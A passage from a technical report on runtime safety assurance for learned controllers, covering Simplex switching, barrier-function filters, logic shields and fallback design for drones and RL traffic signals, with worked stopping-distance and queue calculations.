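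The monitor therefore has to act while the drone is still in the *recoverable set*, the states from which the fallback controller can keep it safe. Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023), in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, give a formal definition. Let $B$ be the unsafe states, and let $D(q,S)$ be the state that follows $q$ after one step under the fallback controller $S$. A set $R$ is recoverable if

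$$R \cap B = \emptyset \quad\text{and}\quad D(q,S) \in R \;\text{ for every } q \in R.$$

The set $R$ contains no unsafe state, and once the drone is in $R$, the fallback controller keeps it there. Under the switching rule, the policy $U$ may act only if its next step keeps the drone in $R$, that is, if $D(q,U) \in R$. Otherwise the fallback controller acts. If the model $D$ is right, a drone that starts in $R$ therefore never reaches an unsafe state, whatever the policy does.

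Many monitors instead simulate the policy a few seconds ahead and switch to the fallback controller if the simulation breaks a limit. Miller and colleagues show with a three-state example how this can fail. The policy moves the system into a state that is not itself unsafe, but from which both controllers lead directly to an unsafe one. A monitor that predicts one step ahead detects the danger only once the system is in that state, when switching no longer helps. Predicting further ahead does not solve the problem in general, because a violation can become unavoidable before it comes within the prediction's range. In their simulations of vehicles following one another, monitors of this type often allowed safety violations. The monitor needs to predict what would happen if the *fallback controller* took over after the policy's next step.

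Switching to the fallback at the edge of the recoverable set can be overcautious. A policy might be able to fly the drone around a tight corner at speed, while a fallback controller that only brakes in a straight line would hit the wall. The monitor then has to block the turn, even if the policy would complete it safely every time. A more agile fallback would let the monitor allow the turn, but it would be harder to verify.

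For a straight geofence, engineers can derive a formula for the recoverable set in advance. This may be impractical among buildings, so the monitor can instead simulate the fallback's path at every check. Hobbs and colleagues require the simulated path to stay within the limits and to end somewhere known to be safe, such as a stationary hover clear of obstacles. The prediction becomes less accurate as the path gets longer.

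### How far from the geofence the monitor must act

The example drone's 45 m stopping distance combines the delay and the braking:

$$vt + \frac{v^2}{2a} = 15 \times 0.5 + \frac{15^2}{2 \times 3} = 7.5 + 37.5 = 45\ \text{m}.$$

With 5 m added for wind and position error, the monitor must hand over control when the drone is still 50 m from the boundary. The 0.5 s delay has to include the wait for the monitor's next check. If the monitor checks only five times a second, the drone can travel 3 m during that wait.

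Small changes in the conditions use up the margin:

| Conditions | Distance needed | Left of the 50 m |
|---|---|---|
| As designed | 45.0 m | 5.0 m |
| Delay of 0.8 s | 49.5 m | 0.5 m |
| Delay of 1 s | 52.5 m | −2.5 m |
| Ground speed of 16 m/s | 50.7 m | −0.7 m |
| Ground speed of 20 m/s | 76.7 m | −26.7 m |
| Braking at only 2.5 m/s² | 52.5 m | −2.5 m |

As with the tailwind in the safety case, the 50 m trigger is valid only if something caps the drone's *ground* speed at 15 m/s, because even 1 m/s of extra speed uses up the 5 m margin. With that cap, the margin can cover gusts during braking and errors in the position reading.

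Deviations can also add up. A delay of 0.6 s, a ground speed of 15.5 m/s and a position error of 2 m are each harmless alone, but when all three occur together the drone needs a distance of 51.3 m. A team that tests one fault at a time would miss this combined effect and pass the drone.

The trigger distance could instead vary with speed. At 5 m/s the drone needs only about 12 m including the margin, so it could patrol much closer to the fence. But the trigger distance must then allow for the worst command the policy could give during the delay before the brakes take effect. Suppose the trigger distance at 13.5 m/s is 42.1 m. If the policy is accelerating the drone at 3 m/s² when the monitor acts, the drone reaches 15 m/s before it starts to brake. It stops 44.6 m from the trigger point, which is 2.5 m past the boundary, even with no wind and a perfect position reading.

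### Adjusting commands instead of switching controllers

Simplex leaves the policy alone until the trigger and then removes it completely, whereas a safety filter only adjusts its commands. Many filters use a *control barrier function*, a function $h(x)$ of the drone's state $x$ that is zero or positive when the state is safe. The filter allows only commands that satisfy

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h,$$

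where $\alpha$ is a positive constant that the designers choose. Far inside the safe region $h$ is large, so the condition lets it fall quickly. Closer to the edge it may fall only slowly, and at the edge it may not fall at all.

For the drone's geofence, $h$ can be the distance to the boundary minus everything needed to stop, including the 5 m margin:

$$h = d - 5 - 0.5v - \frac{v^2}{6}.$$

Plain distance would not work as $h$. Its rate of change depends only on the drone's speed, which a command to the rotors cannot change instantly, so the condition would place no limit on the command. With the speed terms included, and with $u$ as the acceleration towards the fence, the condition becomes

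$$u \le \frac{\alpha h - v}{0.5 + v/3}.$$

If $\alpha = 0.5$ per second and a drone is flying toward the fence at 15 m/s, the filter forbids further acceleration once the drone is 80 m away. If it were still flying at 15 m/s, it would have to brake at a rate of at least 1.4 m/s² at 65 m and 2.7 m/s² at 50 m, both within its braking limit. Doubling $\alpha$ delays the first intervention from 80 m to 65 m but makes the braking more abrupt.

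At each step the filter solves a small optimization problem to find the permitted command closest to the policy's own:

$$u^* = \arg\min_{u}\; \lVert u - u_{\text{policy}} \rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h \;\text{ and }\; |u| \le 3\ \text{m/s}^2.$$

If the policy's command is to speed up towards the fence and turn left, the filter can remove the motion towards the fence and keep the turn. The main practical advantage of filtering is that the drone keeps patrolling along the boundary, whereas Simplex would have stopped it.

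Filtering is harder to get right, though, because engineers must find an $h$ for which a permitted command always exists within the drone's braking limit. For complex machines, this is the hardest part. The formula above also treats the delay as extra distance and assumes that commands take effect at once, so a proof for the real drone would need to model the delay. Hobbs and colleagues describe a version that holds for every disturbance within stated bounds, but a stronger gust could still push the drone into a state where the optimization has no solution. They recommend keeping a backup controller for that case. The drone also needs one if the policy crashes and sends no command, because the filter then has nothing to adjust. A filtered drone should therefore have a Simplex switch behind the filter.

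### Shields built from logical rules

Some safety rules concern the order of events, which a formula about distance and speed does not capture well. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, write such rules in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. For instance,

$$G\,(b \rightarrow X r)$$

means that always ($G$), if the battery has reached its reserve ($b$), the next command ($X$) is to return home ($r$). Software then builds a *shield*, a component that enforces the rules on whatever the policy chooses.

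The software that builds the shield treats the problem as a game between the system and its surroundings. On each turn the surroundings make any move the model allows, such as a gust or a lost link, and the system answers with a command. The software finds every state from which the system can keep to the rules forever, whatever moves the surroundings make. The shield then blocks any command that could lead out of those states. In Alshiekh and colleagues' example, a car heading for a cliff has to slow down long before it reaches the edge. These winning states serve the same purpose as the recoverable set in Simplex.

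A shield can act before the policy, by giving it a list of safe actions, or after it, by replacing an unsafe choice. The signal software that removes illegal phase pairs before each decision is a simple example of the first type. Either way, the shield interferes only when an action could break a rule, and it can protect the system both during training and in service.

The game needs a finite and fairly coarse model, which must err on the side of caution. Suppose the model divides distance into 10 m bands and speed into 5 m/s bands. A drone 49 m from the fence at 11 m/s needs only about 31 m to stop, including the margin. The shield has to treat it as 40 m away at 15 m/s, which is too late to stop, so it must keep the drone out of that combination of bands. Finer bands waste less space but increase the number of states. Shields therefore seem best suited to choices between a few options,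 such as continuing the patrol or going home, while barrier functions seem best suited to continuous commands such as acceleration.

### The Guardrails flight tests

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes flight tests of a filtering system called Guardrails on the VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter jet that the US Air Force uses to test flight software. The aircraft flew 14 test scenarios in September 2024. To the researchers' knowledge, this was the first use of control barrier functions on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft.

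Guardrails does not solve an optimization problem. It continually simulates a backup manoeuvre, in this case a level 180-degree turn, and calculates how close that manoeuvre would come to breaking a limit. It then mixes the two commands:

$$u = (1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{pilot}} + \lambda\,u_{\text{backup}}, \qquad \lambda = e^{-\beta \max(0,\,h)}.$$

Here $h$ is the safety margin of the simulated manoeuvre, and the constant $\beta$ determines how sharply control passes to the backup. When the margin is large, $\lambda$ is close to zero and the pilot flies normally. When the margin is gone, $\lambda$ is 1 and the backup has full control.

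The system enforced a load limit of 0.2–4 g, an altitude floor of 18,700 feet and ceiling of 22,700 feet, a geofence, and several combinations of these. A human pilot supplied the commands and tried to break the limits, in one test by repeatedly banking towards the geofence. The altitude and geofence limits held every time. The measured load exceeded its limit by fractions of a g because the system capped only the commanded load and the real aircraft responded less smoothly than the model. The jet also bobbed near the altitude limits as control alternated between the pilot and the backup. The model did not include wind.

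The mathematics does not depend on whether a pilot or a learned policy issues the commands, and a pilot trying to break the limits is a tougher test than a policy that usually stays within them. However, the proof assumes that the commands change without sudden jumps as the aircraft's state changes, and a policy that picks from a list of fixed actions would break this assumption. A network might also produce rapid command patterns that no human pilot would. Fourteen successes would be compatible with a failure rate of nearly one in five. The pilot could also disengage the system, as happened at the end of one test, whereas an unattended drone has no pilot to do this.

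In earlier outdoor flights, again with a human pilot giving commands, the same approach stopped a quadrotor flying at over 100 km/h, nearly twice the example drone's speed, before it could cross a geofence.

### A fallback outside its own proof

A proof about a fallback controller applies only to the machine and settings it covers. In *Learning When to Act*, Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) trained policies in simulation to choose both a command and how long to hold it before the next update. Longer intervals save computing and communication. A monitor predicts the next state with a simplified model, and if the prediction crosses a threshold, a precomputed fallback takes over and updates at the shortest permitted interval. The fallback is a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard controller that pushes a system back towards a balance point.

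The researchers proved that, in the simplified model, a measure of the system's total deviation from balance never grows from one fallback update to the next. Numerical checks confirmed the condition for a pendulum, a pole balanced on a cart, and a quadrotor confined to a vertical plane. The condition fails for their full three-dimensional quadrotor. Its shortest interval between updates is 0.04 s, but the fallback is stable only up to about 0.037 s. At 0.04 s, some deviations grow by 19% per update, which makes them nearly six times as large after 0.4 s.

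The learned policy never triggered the fallback in the reported tests, even when the researchers changed this quadrotor's mass by 30% or disturbed its thrust. When the fallback LQR flew alone at the 0.04 s interval, a measure of the drone's rotation rate was about 38 times as large as under the policy. If the policy had failed, the monitor would have switched to this worse controller.

Haroon and colleagues state that the certificate does not apply and that they chose this case to see how far training alone would go. They suggest remedies, such as shortening the interval or redesigning the fallback for the existing interval. But a record of no takeovers doesn't show whether the fallback works. This is a good reason to stage takeovers, using the exact update rate and hardware that the drone will use in service.

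### Last resorts

Braking to a standstill keeps the drone inside its geofence, but the drone must then end its flight, and every way of doing so is dangerous under some faults.

| Last resort | What must still work | When it is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Hover | All rotors, position sensing, battery | Low battery, lost position, an aircraft approaching |
| Return home | As for hovering, plus up to 300 s of charge and a clear route | Strong headwind, wrong position, new obstacles on the route |
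| Land at once | Rotors and height sensing | People, traffic or water below |
| Parachute | Release mechanism and enough height to open | Low altitude, strong wind, a busy road downwind |
| Motor cut | Only the cut-off circuit | Anyone below or ahead of the drone |

Hovering is a sensible response to a short loss of the radio link. But without a position fix, the drone drifts with the wind, and a 5 m/s wind carries it 300 m in a minute. Hovering also uses up the charge the drone needs to get home. A time limit on the hover prevents this, but the drone must have somewhere to go when the time runs out.

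A parachute softens the impact but gives up control of where the drone lands. From 60 m, a drone descending at 5 m/s takes 12 s to reach the ground, and a 5 m/s wind carries it 60 m in that time. This drift alone covers the full width of the ground strip around the contingency volume, without counting the speed the drone already had.

Cutting the motors brings the drone down much sooner. Without air resistance, a drone flying forward at 15 m/s would fall 60 m in 3.5 s, travel about 52 m forward, and hit the ground at a vertical speed of 34 m/s. It would probably stay within the strip but could kill anyone it hit. Cutting the motors is defensible mainly when a drone is out of control and heading for a place where a crash would do more harm.

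A drone's fallback controller should use the mildest option that does not depend on the failed part. If only the policy has crashed, the drone can brake and fly home. If the drone has lost its position, it can neither hover in place nor fly home, so it should land while it can still sense its height, preferably after using a camera to move clear of people. A quadrotor that loses a rotor cannot hover normally and needs a parachute. A separate circuit should be able to cut the motors and then release the parachute, because a frozen flight computer can do neither. The motors have to stop first because the propellers may otherwise cut the parachute's lines.

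*Safe Experimentation with LLM-Controlled UAVs* (Harris, 2025) presents requirements drawn from tests of a drone controlled by a large language model. Harris's company makes run-time assurance software. One requirement is to prove that each recovery action brings the drone to a safe state for the specific type of violation. Hovering might be enough for a geofence violation, but not when a helicopter is approaching, because the drone then usually has to descend.

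A drone can also be close to breaking two limits at once. Hobbs and colleagues describe a modular design that deals with the most critical threat first, so it might pull an aircraft away from the ground but send it across a geofence. An integrated design could look for a manoeuvre that respects both limits, but it costs more and takes longer to develop. For the example drone, the team should at least write down the order of priority and test combinations of threats, such as an aircraft approaching while the drone is 50 m from its boundary.

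### Faults that mislead both controllers

The monitor can fail at the same moment as the policy if both use the same sensor. Suppose reflections from tall buildings shift the drone's satellite position by 30 m. The monitor hands control to the fallback when it measures 50 m to the fence, but the drone is by then only 20 m away. The drone stops 25 m outside the fence, although the policy, monitor and fallback all worked as designed.

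Installing a second satellite receiver of the same type does little to prevent this, since the reflections would probably cause errors in both. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) suggests using different algorithms or types of sensor, which share fewer faults. On the drone, the monitor could compare the satellite position with one calculated from a downward-facing camera and motion sensors.

Simple checks also catch some errors. Hobbs and colleagues mention monitoring for components that stop sending their regular signal and for values outside a reasonable range. A drone limited to 15 m/s cannot move 30 m in a tenth of a second, so a jump of that size in its reported position must be an error. But a slow drift of 0.5 m/s would pass the check and still add up to 30 m in a minute. Detecting unfamiliar conditions is a separate problem, and harder than detecting faulty readings.

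How a system responds to a fault matters as much as detecting it. Auto GCAS stays inactive when a subsystem it relies on has failed, which makes sense because the pilot can still fly the jet and a false manoeuvre could be deadly. On an unattended drone, the same rule would leave an untrusted policy flying without a monitor. If the monitor loses its sensors, the drone should instead use a last resort that does not need them.

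The learned controller and its fallback use the same rotors and usually the same battery, so switching between them cannot help if those parts fail. The team has to guard against such faults with conventional reliability engineering or a parachute.

### Repeated takeovers

If the policy regains control as soon as the fallback controller has made the drone safe, the two can alternate many times a second. The fallback brakes briefly until the drone is recoverable again, the policy accelerates towards the fence, and the monitor switches back to the fallback. Each switch may be safe in theory, but constant reversals can wear out components and unsettle the drone in ways that a simple model leaves out. Harris lists avoiding frequent toggling as a separate requirement.

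The usual remedy is a *latch*, which keeps the fallback in control until a release condition is met. Auto GCAS holds its manoeuvre until the jet is on a collision-free course. The example drone might have to stop and fly 20 m back from its trigger point before the policy regains control. Designers can also make the takeover final, so that the drone always lands afterwards.

The choice affects the safety case. The earlier containment argument assumed one takeover per flight and a failure in no more than one takeover in 1,000. If a faulty policy could trigger ten takeovers on the same flight, the chance of leaving the geofence on that flight would rise to about one in 100. Two or three takeovers in a flight are also good evidence that something is wrong with the policy, so it would be reasonable to cap the number and have the fallback controller fly the drone home once the cap is reached. If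 the policy learns in service, takeovers also change the data it learns from.

### Fallbacks that operators switch off

A very cautious monitor may protect nobody, because its users may turn it off. During the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to do so, according to Hobbs and colleagues. Its designers therefore put doing no harm first, not interfering second, and preventing collisions third. In a 1995 study, pilots dived at the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. Based on the results, the designers decided that an automatic recovery should start with less than 1.5 s to spare, so that it would not interrupt an attentive pilot.

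The operator of an unattended drone can change its settings between flights and has commercial reasons to do so. In a square geofence 400 m across, a fixed trigger 50 m from the boundary leaves the policy 56% of the area. If the team allows for a ground speed of 20 m/s instead of capping it, the trigger moves to about 82 m and the share drops to 35%. An operator who has paid for a patrol of the whole square would be tempted to shrink the margin. A trigger that varies with speed is much better, since it leaves nearly 90% of the square available to a drone flying at 5 m/s. Harris also requires the system to log every intervention and its cause, which helps the operator fix recurring problems.

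Learning when to trigger the fallback can also reduce unnecessary takeovers. Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer (2020) did this for a simulated six-rotor drone in *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning*. The fallback cut the motors and released a parachute, so it could not be reversed. In random winds, the drone left its permitted volume on about a quarter of flights without intervention. Training penalized the trigger one point for leaving the volume and a smaller, adjustable amount for using the parachute. The trigger combined distance to the boundary, speed and wind in a linear formula, which is far easier to inspect than a neural network.

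Training by trial and error was difficult because each time the trigger tried the parachute, the flight ended. Even a 0.5% chance of trying it at each step would release the parachute on more than 99% of 1,000-step flights. The researchers solved this by starting the training with flights in which a hand-written rule released the parachute at a fixed distance from the boundary. The learned trigger consistently kept more flights inside the volume than that rule did at the same rate of parachute use.

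This comparison is weaker support for learning than it seems, because the fixed rule ignored speed and wind. It mainly shows that a trigger should take them into account, which the stopping-distance formula can do without training. The simulated parachute also slowed only the drone's vertical motion, whereas a real one would drift in the same wind that was pushing the drone towards the boundary.

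Miller and colleagues also trained a neural network to decide when to switch controllers, including when to return control to the untrusted one. They proved that the best possible switching rule is safe if any safe rule exists and the penalty for a violation is large enough. With their discount factor of 0.995 and 400-step episodes, the required penalty is about 1,500 times the largest reward for a single step. The trained network had no violations in the reported scenarios and often let the untrusted controller fly over 50% more than the conventional monitors did. But training only approximates the best rule, so the proof does not cover the network they tested. In most scenarios, the conventional monitors also switched at the edge of the unsafe set, a method that Miller and colleagues had ruled out with a counterexample.

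A learned trigger is acceptable if a calculated one remains as a backup. The learned trigger can then activate the fallback early, for instance when gusts make trouble likely, and the 50 m rule still applies if it doesn't. This can make the drone safer, but it cannot give the policy more space to fly in. That requires a more accurate recoverable set, a shorter delay or better brakes.

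## Fallback layers for traffic signals

A traffic signal already contains older equipment that can run the intersection if the learned policy fails, whereas engineers have to add a backup controller to a drone. For signals, designers mainly have to decide which equipment takes over after each type of fault and ensure that the policy cannot bypass it.

| Layer | What it does | What it depends on |
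|---|---|---|
| Conflict monitor | Forces flashing if the lamps show a forbidden combination | Voltages on the lamp circuits |
| Local controller | Enforces phase order, minimum and maximum greens, clearance times | Its own timers and settings |
| Conventional plan | Chooses the greens when no policy is in charge | A clock, plus detectors if the plan is actuated |
| Learned policy | Requests the next green or its length | Cameras or other detectors, and often a network link |

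The monitor is the layer closest to the street. It measures the voltages that light the lamps, and a newer version, the malfunction management unit, also exchanges data with the controller, according to the U.S. Access Board. When the monitor detects a conflict, relays disconnect the lamps from the controller and connect them to the flasher. Under Caltrans' *Transportation Electrical Equipment Specifications* (2025), the colour of the flash is set by plug-in blocks, which the policy cannot change, and the cabinet leaves the factory with red blocks on every vehicle channel.

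The local controller decides when a green may start and end. FHWA gives typical minimum greens of 7–15 s for through traffic on a major road with a speed limit of 40 mph or less. It warns that very short greens surprise drivers and may lead to rear-end crashes. If a pedestrian needs longer than the maximum green allows, the controller extends the green until the pedestrian clearance ends.

For the conventional plan, engineers can choose actuated or fixed-time control. To get fixed timings from a modern controller, they set each maximum green to the length they want and place a *recall*, a standing request for service, on every phase. A controller usually has a schedule of plans for different times of day, some coordinated with neighbouring signals and some not ("free"). Control-centre staff can also switch plans (Mid-America Regional Council, 2023).

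The policy should only be able to send requests to the controller, and each request should expire. If the policy requests a hold on the main street's green and then crashes, a hold without an expiry time could last until somebody notices.

### An illegal request

Suppose the main street at the example intersection turns green at 0 s, and a walk signal starts for people crossing the side street. At 5 s the policy outputs a command to turn the side street green as well. The local controller rejects the command immediately because the two greens conflict, and road users notice nothing.

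If the policy instead outputs a *switch* to the side street, the command is legal but too early. The controller first finishes the 7 s walk signal and the 13.1 s pedestrian clearance, which end at 20.1 s. Yellow then lasts until 23.4 s and all-red until 25.3 s, when the side street gets its green.

The monitor matters if the controller itself fails, or if a faulty switch lights the side street's green anyway. Monitors typically respond to conflicting greens within about half a second by switching all approaches to flashing red. Most drivers waiting on the side street would not have moved by then, because they need roughly a second to respond to a green. A main-street driver travelling at 50 km/h needs 46 m to stop comfortably, so one who is 30 m away when the flashing starts enters the intersection about two seconds later.

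The monitor can start flashing the signals at any moment, but Caltrans (2026) allows a planned change to flashing only at set points in the signal's cycle, such as the end of the main street's red. Software that flags the policy as unreliable should therefore hand over to a conventional plan, which can continue from the current green without an abrupt change.

The monitor can also fail without any visible sign. Reno A&E's *MMU-1600G Series Operation Manual* (2015) recommends testing it at least once a year. If a monitor breaks at a random time between annual tests, the intersection goes without its protection for six months on average. A safety case that relies on the monitor has to account for that gap.

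### A frozen camera feed

Now suppose the side street's camera freezes on an image of an empty road, so the policy keeps the main street green. A driver arrives on the side street at 10 s and waits. The monitor detects no conflict, and the local controller detects no broken rule.

Switching to actuated control would not help if it uses the same camera. Actuated control skips a phase when no detector registers demand for it, so the driver the camera missed would still be waiting. A drone has the same problem when its monitor and policy share a faulty position sensor. The fallback here has to be a recall on the side street, which gives that street a green in every cycle whether or not the camera detects a vehicle.

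If the camera freezes on a long queue instead, the side street gets its maximum green of 50 s every time, even when it is empty. FHWA describes this kind of fault, a constant request for service, as the normal way for a detector to fail. The unnecessary wait is annoying for main-street drivers, but the maximum green limits the delay.

How quickly a fault is detected depends on the check. A live video image always varies slightly between frames, so software can spot an exact repeat within a second or two. That check fails if the camera is working but the car-counting software keeps repeating its last count. Ohio DOT's *Traffic Signal Controller Material* requires controllers to check for both constant calls and an absence of calls, but these checks need time to distinguish a fault from a lack of traffic. If 60 cars an hour arrive at random, the probability of an empty ten minutes is about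 1 in 22,000, so an alarm after ten minutes is reasonable. At night, with six cars an hour, the same alarm would go off in 37% of ten-minute periods. Waiting an hour cuts that to 0.25%, but leaves a driver stuck for up to an hour.

A recall on every phase at night avoids the problem. Main-street drivers then sometimes stop for nobody, which seems a small price.

### A lost network link

If the policy runs on a remote server, a broken link stops its requests from reaching the signal controller. In the example, the link fails at 0 s, just after a request arrives. The next requests are due at 5 s and 10 s. The controller could switch to its conventional plan at the first missed request or wait until it has missed more.

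In the *MDRC* test at a real intersection, about 0.21% of control cycles had no decision available. At one decision every 5 s, that is about 37 misses a day, so a controller that switched to its fallback at the first miss would change over too often. If misses were independent, two in a row would happen about once every 13 days. Real network faults tend to cluster, so double misses are probably more frequent, but switching after the second miss, at 10 s, still looks like a sensible compromise.

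Until then, the controller keeps the current green within its usual limits. Drivers would probably notice no change at the switch, but they might stop more often afterwards because the signal no longer responds to its neighbours. A controller with an accurate clock can avoid some of these extra stops by running a stored coordinated plan. For signals 150 m apart on a 50 km/h street, each green should start about 11 s after the previous one, so even a 5 s clock error would remove much of the benefit.

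### A starved side street

In the last fault, all the equipment works, but the policy has learned to alternate between the main street's through traffic and its left turns, both of which have long queues. A car arrives on the side street at 0 s.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 s | Main-street through traffic gets a green |
| 50 s | That green reaches its maximum, and the policy chooses the left turns |
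| 55.2 s | The left turns get a green |
| 105.2 s | That green reaches its maximum, and the policy chooses through traffic again |
| 110.4 s | Through traffic gets a green, and pedestrians get a walk signal |
| 165.6 s | A controller with a fixed order of four stages would have served the side street by now |

Every interval in this sequence is correct, so neither the monitor nor the usual timers will intervene. The driver eventually decides that the signal is broken and either turns around or drives through the red and risks a crash.

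If the local controller enforces a waiting limit of 120 s, it overrules the policy 9.6 s into the second through green. It must let the pedestrians finish crossing, which takes until 130.5 s, and then run the yellow and all-red, so the side street gets its green at 135.7 s. In the worst case, the limit expires just as a walk signal begins, and the wait is about 145 s.

Even with this rule, drivers can wait much longer than the limit. Suppose the policy gives the side street a 7 s green every 150 s. By FHWA's rule of 3 s plus 2 s per queued car, each green clears two cars, or 48 an hour. If 60 an hour arrive, the queue grows by 12 an hour. After three hours it holds 36 cars and is about 270 m long. The last driver needs 18 greens to get through, which takes 45 minutes, even though the movement as a whole never waits longer than its limit. The limit should therefore apply to each vehicle's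 wait. Alternatively, the controller could hand over to actuated control when a queue remains after two greens in a row. Actuated control would extend the green while cars were still arriving, and a 50 s green clears about 23 of them.

### Flashing as a last resort

Flashing red on every approach preserves the equipment's most important safety guarantee, that conflicting movements never get a green at the same time. Drivers and pedestrians then have to work out whose turn it is, often across several lanes, and pedestrians normally lose their walk signal and the protected crossing time that comes with it. The switch to flashing also adds danger, for example for a driver who is 30 m from the intersection when it happens.

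All-red is a better response to a fault than all-yellow. TxDOT calls for all-red after a malfunction and warns that a mix of yellow and red can confuse drivers. However, Iteris' *Process Signal Control Conflict Monitoring*, a US reference design for traffic systems, has all sides flash yellow. Flashing yellow allows drivers to proceed with caution, so nobody at the example intersection would have to stop.

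Western Systems' *Introducing a New Approach to Cabinet Fault Visibility at Signalized Intersections* reports that when a cabinet starts flashing, drivers become uncertain and queues grow quickly. The company sells monitors and gives no figures, but a rough calculation supports the claim about queues. If 2,400 vehicles an hour arrive, spread evenly over four single-lane approaches, and drivers taking turns get 1,800 an hour through, the total queue grows by ten vehicles a minute. At 7.6 m per vehicle, the queue on each approach lengthens by 19 m a minute, fills a 150 m block in about eight minutes, and then blocks the next intersection.

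For these reasons, signals should switch to flashing only when their lamps can't be trusted, never because the policy alone has failed. If the policy fails, actuated control can replace it, and if the detectors fail, fixed timings can replace actuated control.

### FuzzyLight in two cities

*FuzzyLight* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-month trial of an RL signal controller at 22 intersections in two Chinese cities. Chen and colleagues' statement that nobody had put such a controller into service is therefore now out of date.

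Their design gives the learned part very little freedom. A fixed rule picks the phase with the most waiting vehicles, and RL sets only the length of the green, between a minimum and a maximum. Yellow lasts 3 s and all-red 2 s. They compared the results with one month of the timings that human experts had set:

| Period | Throughput, city 1 | Throughput, city 2 | Stops, city 1 | Stops, city 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
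| Peak | +36% | +24% | −46% | −38% |
| Normal daytime | +22% | +37% | −11% | −4% |
| Off-peak | +3% | +5% | −48% | −50% |

The drop in stops is impressive, especially at peak times. The throughput figures are harder to interpret. Nearly every car that arrives at an intersection over six daytime hours also leaves it, so the 37% rise in city 2 suggests that more cars came during the trial. For safety reasons, the city authorities allowed a comparison only with the existing timings, so the trial can't show whether FuzzyLight beats good actuated control. The paper doesn't include data on crashes, near misses or longest waits.

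The longest waits would be useful to know, because the rule for choosing phases can keep a quiet street on red for a long time. If two busy movements each build up ten waiting cars during every red, a side street has to collect more than ten before its turn comes. At one car a minute, that takes over ten minutes. The paper doesn't mention a limit on waiting or a fallback if the system fails. It states that the minimum green should cover the pedestrian crossing time, but its settings list a minimum of 1 s. That value may apply only to the simulations, which a reviewer would want to check.

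Li and colleagues also don't say whether the networks' parameters kept changing during the three months on the street. They say the method still needs some interaction with its environment to train, and argue that the fixed rule and the limits on green time make early training much less disruptive. If the parameters did change, the published results would describe a series of policies rather than a single one.

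### Beijing's AI signals

Beijing extended AI control to many more traffic signals in 2026. In Haidian district, 19 intersections use a system that can lengthen a green light by 1–15 s when traffic is heavy, according to Beijing Daily's *北京19个路口上线AI红绿灯，拥堵指数下降约19%* (2026). At 13 of them, average speed rose by about 21% and a congestion index fell by about 19%. A large AI model analyses traffic flow and queues, and can produce around 200 timing plans in 50 s.

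Chaoyang district has a separate system at 62 intersections, mainly along Chaoyang Road and in the Wangjing area. Beijing Daily's *“AI交警”上岗北京朝阳62个路口，朝阳路等灯次数少了一半* (2026) reports that average delay at the main intersections fell by more than 15%, and by up to 30% at some. On an off-peak round trip along Chaoyang Road, which passes 58 signals, drivers now stop seven or eight times instead of 18 or 19. The average reduction in stops on main roads was smaller, at 25.2%. Five software agents divide up the work, which includes diagnosing problems, writing new timings and sending them to the signals. They use data from navigation apps, roadside video and the road network.

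Neither report describes its system as reinforcement learning or states whether the system changes its own behaviour in service. *AI Agent Makes Traffic Lights Smarter* (Gong, 2026) notes that the algorithms used in Haidian are proprietary. The reports also don't describe the fallback. Fallback is easier for a system that sends complete timing plans than for a policy that chooses every green, because a local controller can keep running the last plan if the link fails. But a plan written for an hour of heavy traffic would gradually become a poor fit, so it too should expire.

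The Beijing News commentary *“AI交警”上岗，提升通行效率也是治堵良策* (2026) welcomes the Chaoyang system but points out that it depends heavily on sensors and network links. It calls for thorough plans for human takeover and a quick return to conventional control after an equipment fault, extreme weather or a network failure, to prevent widespread traffic chaos. Officers used to watch the worst spots at rush hour and adjust signals by hand. As the software takes over that work, fewer people will be in a position to notice a fault, which makes these fallback plans more urgent.

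### When many intersections fall back together

Ordinary faults rarely coincide. If each of 62 intersections failed independently for one hour a month, an average of less than 0.1 would be out of service at any moment. A server failure or a bad software update, however, could disable all 62 at once.

The consequences depend on which layer takes over. If every signal switched to flashing and needed a crew to visit, ten crews taking half an hour per intersection would need three and a half hours to restore them all. Meanwhile, queues would spread from one intersection to the next. The US manual chapter *Traffic Control Signal Features* tells agencies to provide for flashing, manual control or officers directing traffic when a signal fails, but a city doesn't have enough officers for every intersection.

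If every signal went back to its old timings, drivers could still get through. The reported figures for Chaoyang Road suggest they would make about 11 extra stops per round trip, which would be only a nuisance. But the city would have to keep those timings up to date. After two years under a learned policy, the stored plans may no longer suit the traffic, and nobody would have noticed because nobody was using them. Running them for an hour every few months would be an easy way to test them.

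Uncoordinated signals can also make a jam worse, because a signal that responds only to its own queue may send 20 cars into a block that is already full. The rule against releasing traffic into a full lane should therefore run on the local controller, using a detector at the far end of the block, so that it still works when the network fails.

Restoring the policy everywhere at once after an outage is risky because queues may be longer than any in its training. The city could use conventional control to clear the worst queues first, then restore the policy a few intersections at a time.

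### Attacks through false traffic data

An attacker can misdirect a learned signal without touching its software by feeding it false vehicle counts. Raphael Stern's team at the University of Minnesota simulated this at four intersections in Hennepin County, using real peak and off-peak traffic patterns. CCAT's *Research probes cyber risks in next-generation traffic signals* reports that an RL controller beat fixed timings in normal traffic, but its performance deteriorated quickly when the team added fake vehicles. The fixed timings were unaffected. The article doesn't give the size of the effect.

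Fixed-time signals use no traffic data, so they are immune to this attack. Stern calls them "bulletproof when it comes to cybersecurity," but an attacker who gets into the control centre could still send a networked fixed-time signal a bad timing plan. The comparison also leaves out actuated control, which is the more realistic alternative at many US intersections and which fake detections can also disrupt.

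A conflict monitor cannot catch such an attack because it checks the lamps, and every signal change is still legal. Suppose an attacker adds 20 imaginary cars to the example's side street. The policy then gives that street a 50 s green instead of 7 s. At one car every 2 s, each main-street lane can pass about 21 fewer cars per cycle. The maximum green caps this loss, and the limit on waiting keeps the main street from being shut out entirely.

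FuzzyLight's resistance to noisy data is limited evidence that it would resist an attack. In one simulated network, Li and colleagues found that average travel time rose only from 254 s to 264 s under their standard level of noise, and to 329 s at five times that level. Random errors partly cancel out, but an attacker would choose errors that all push the signal the same way.

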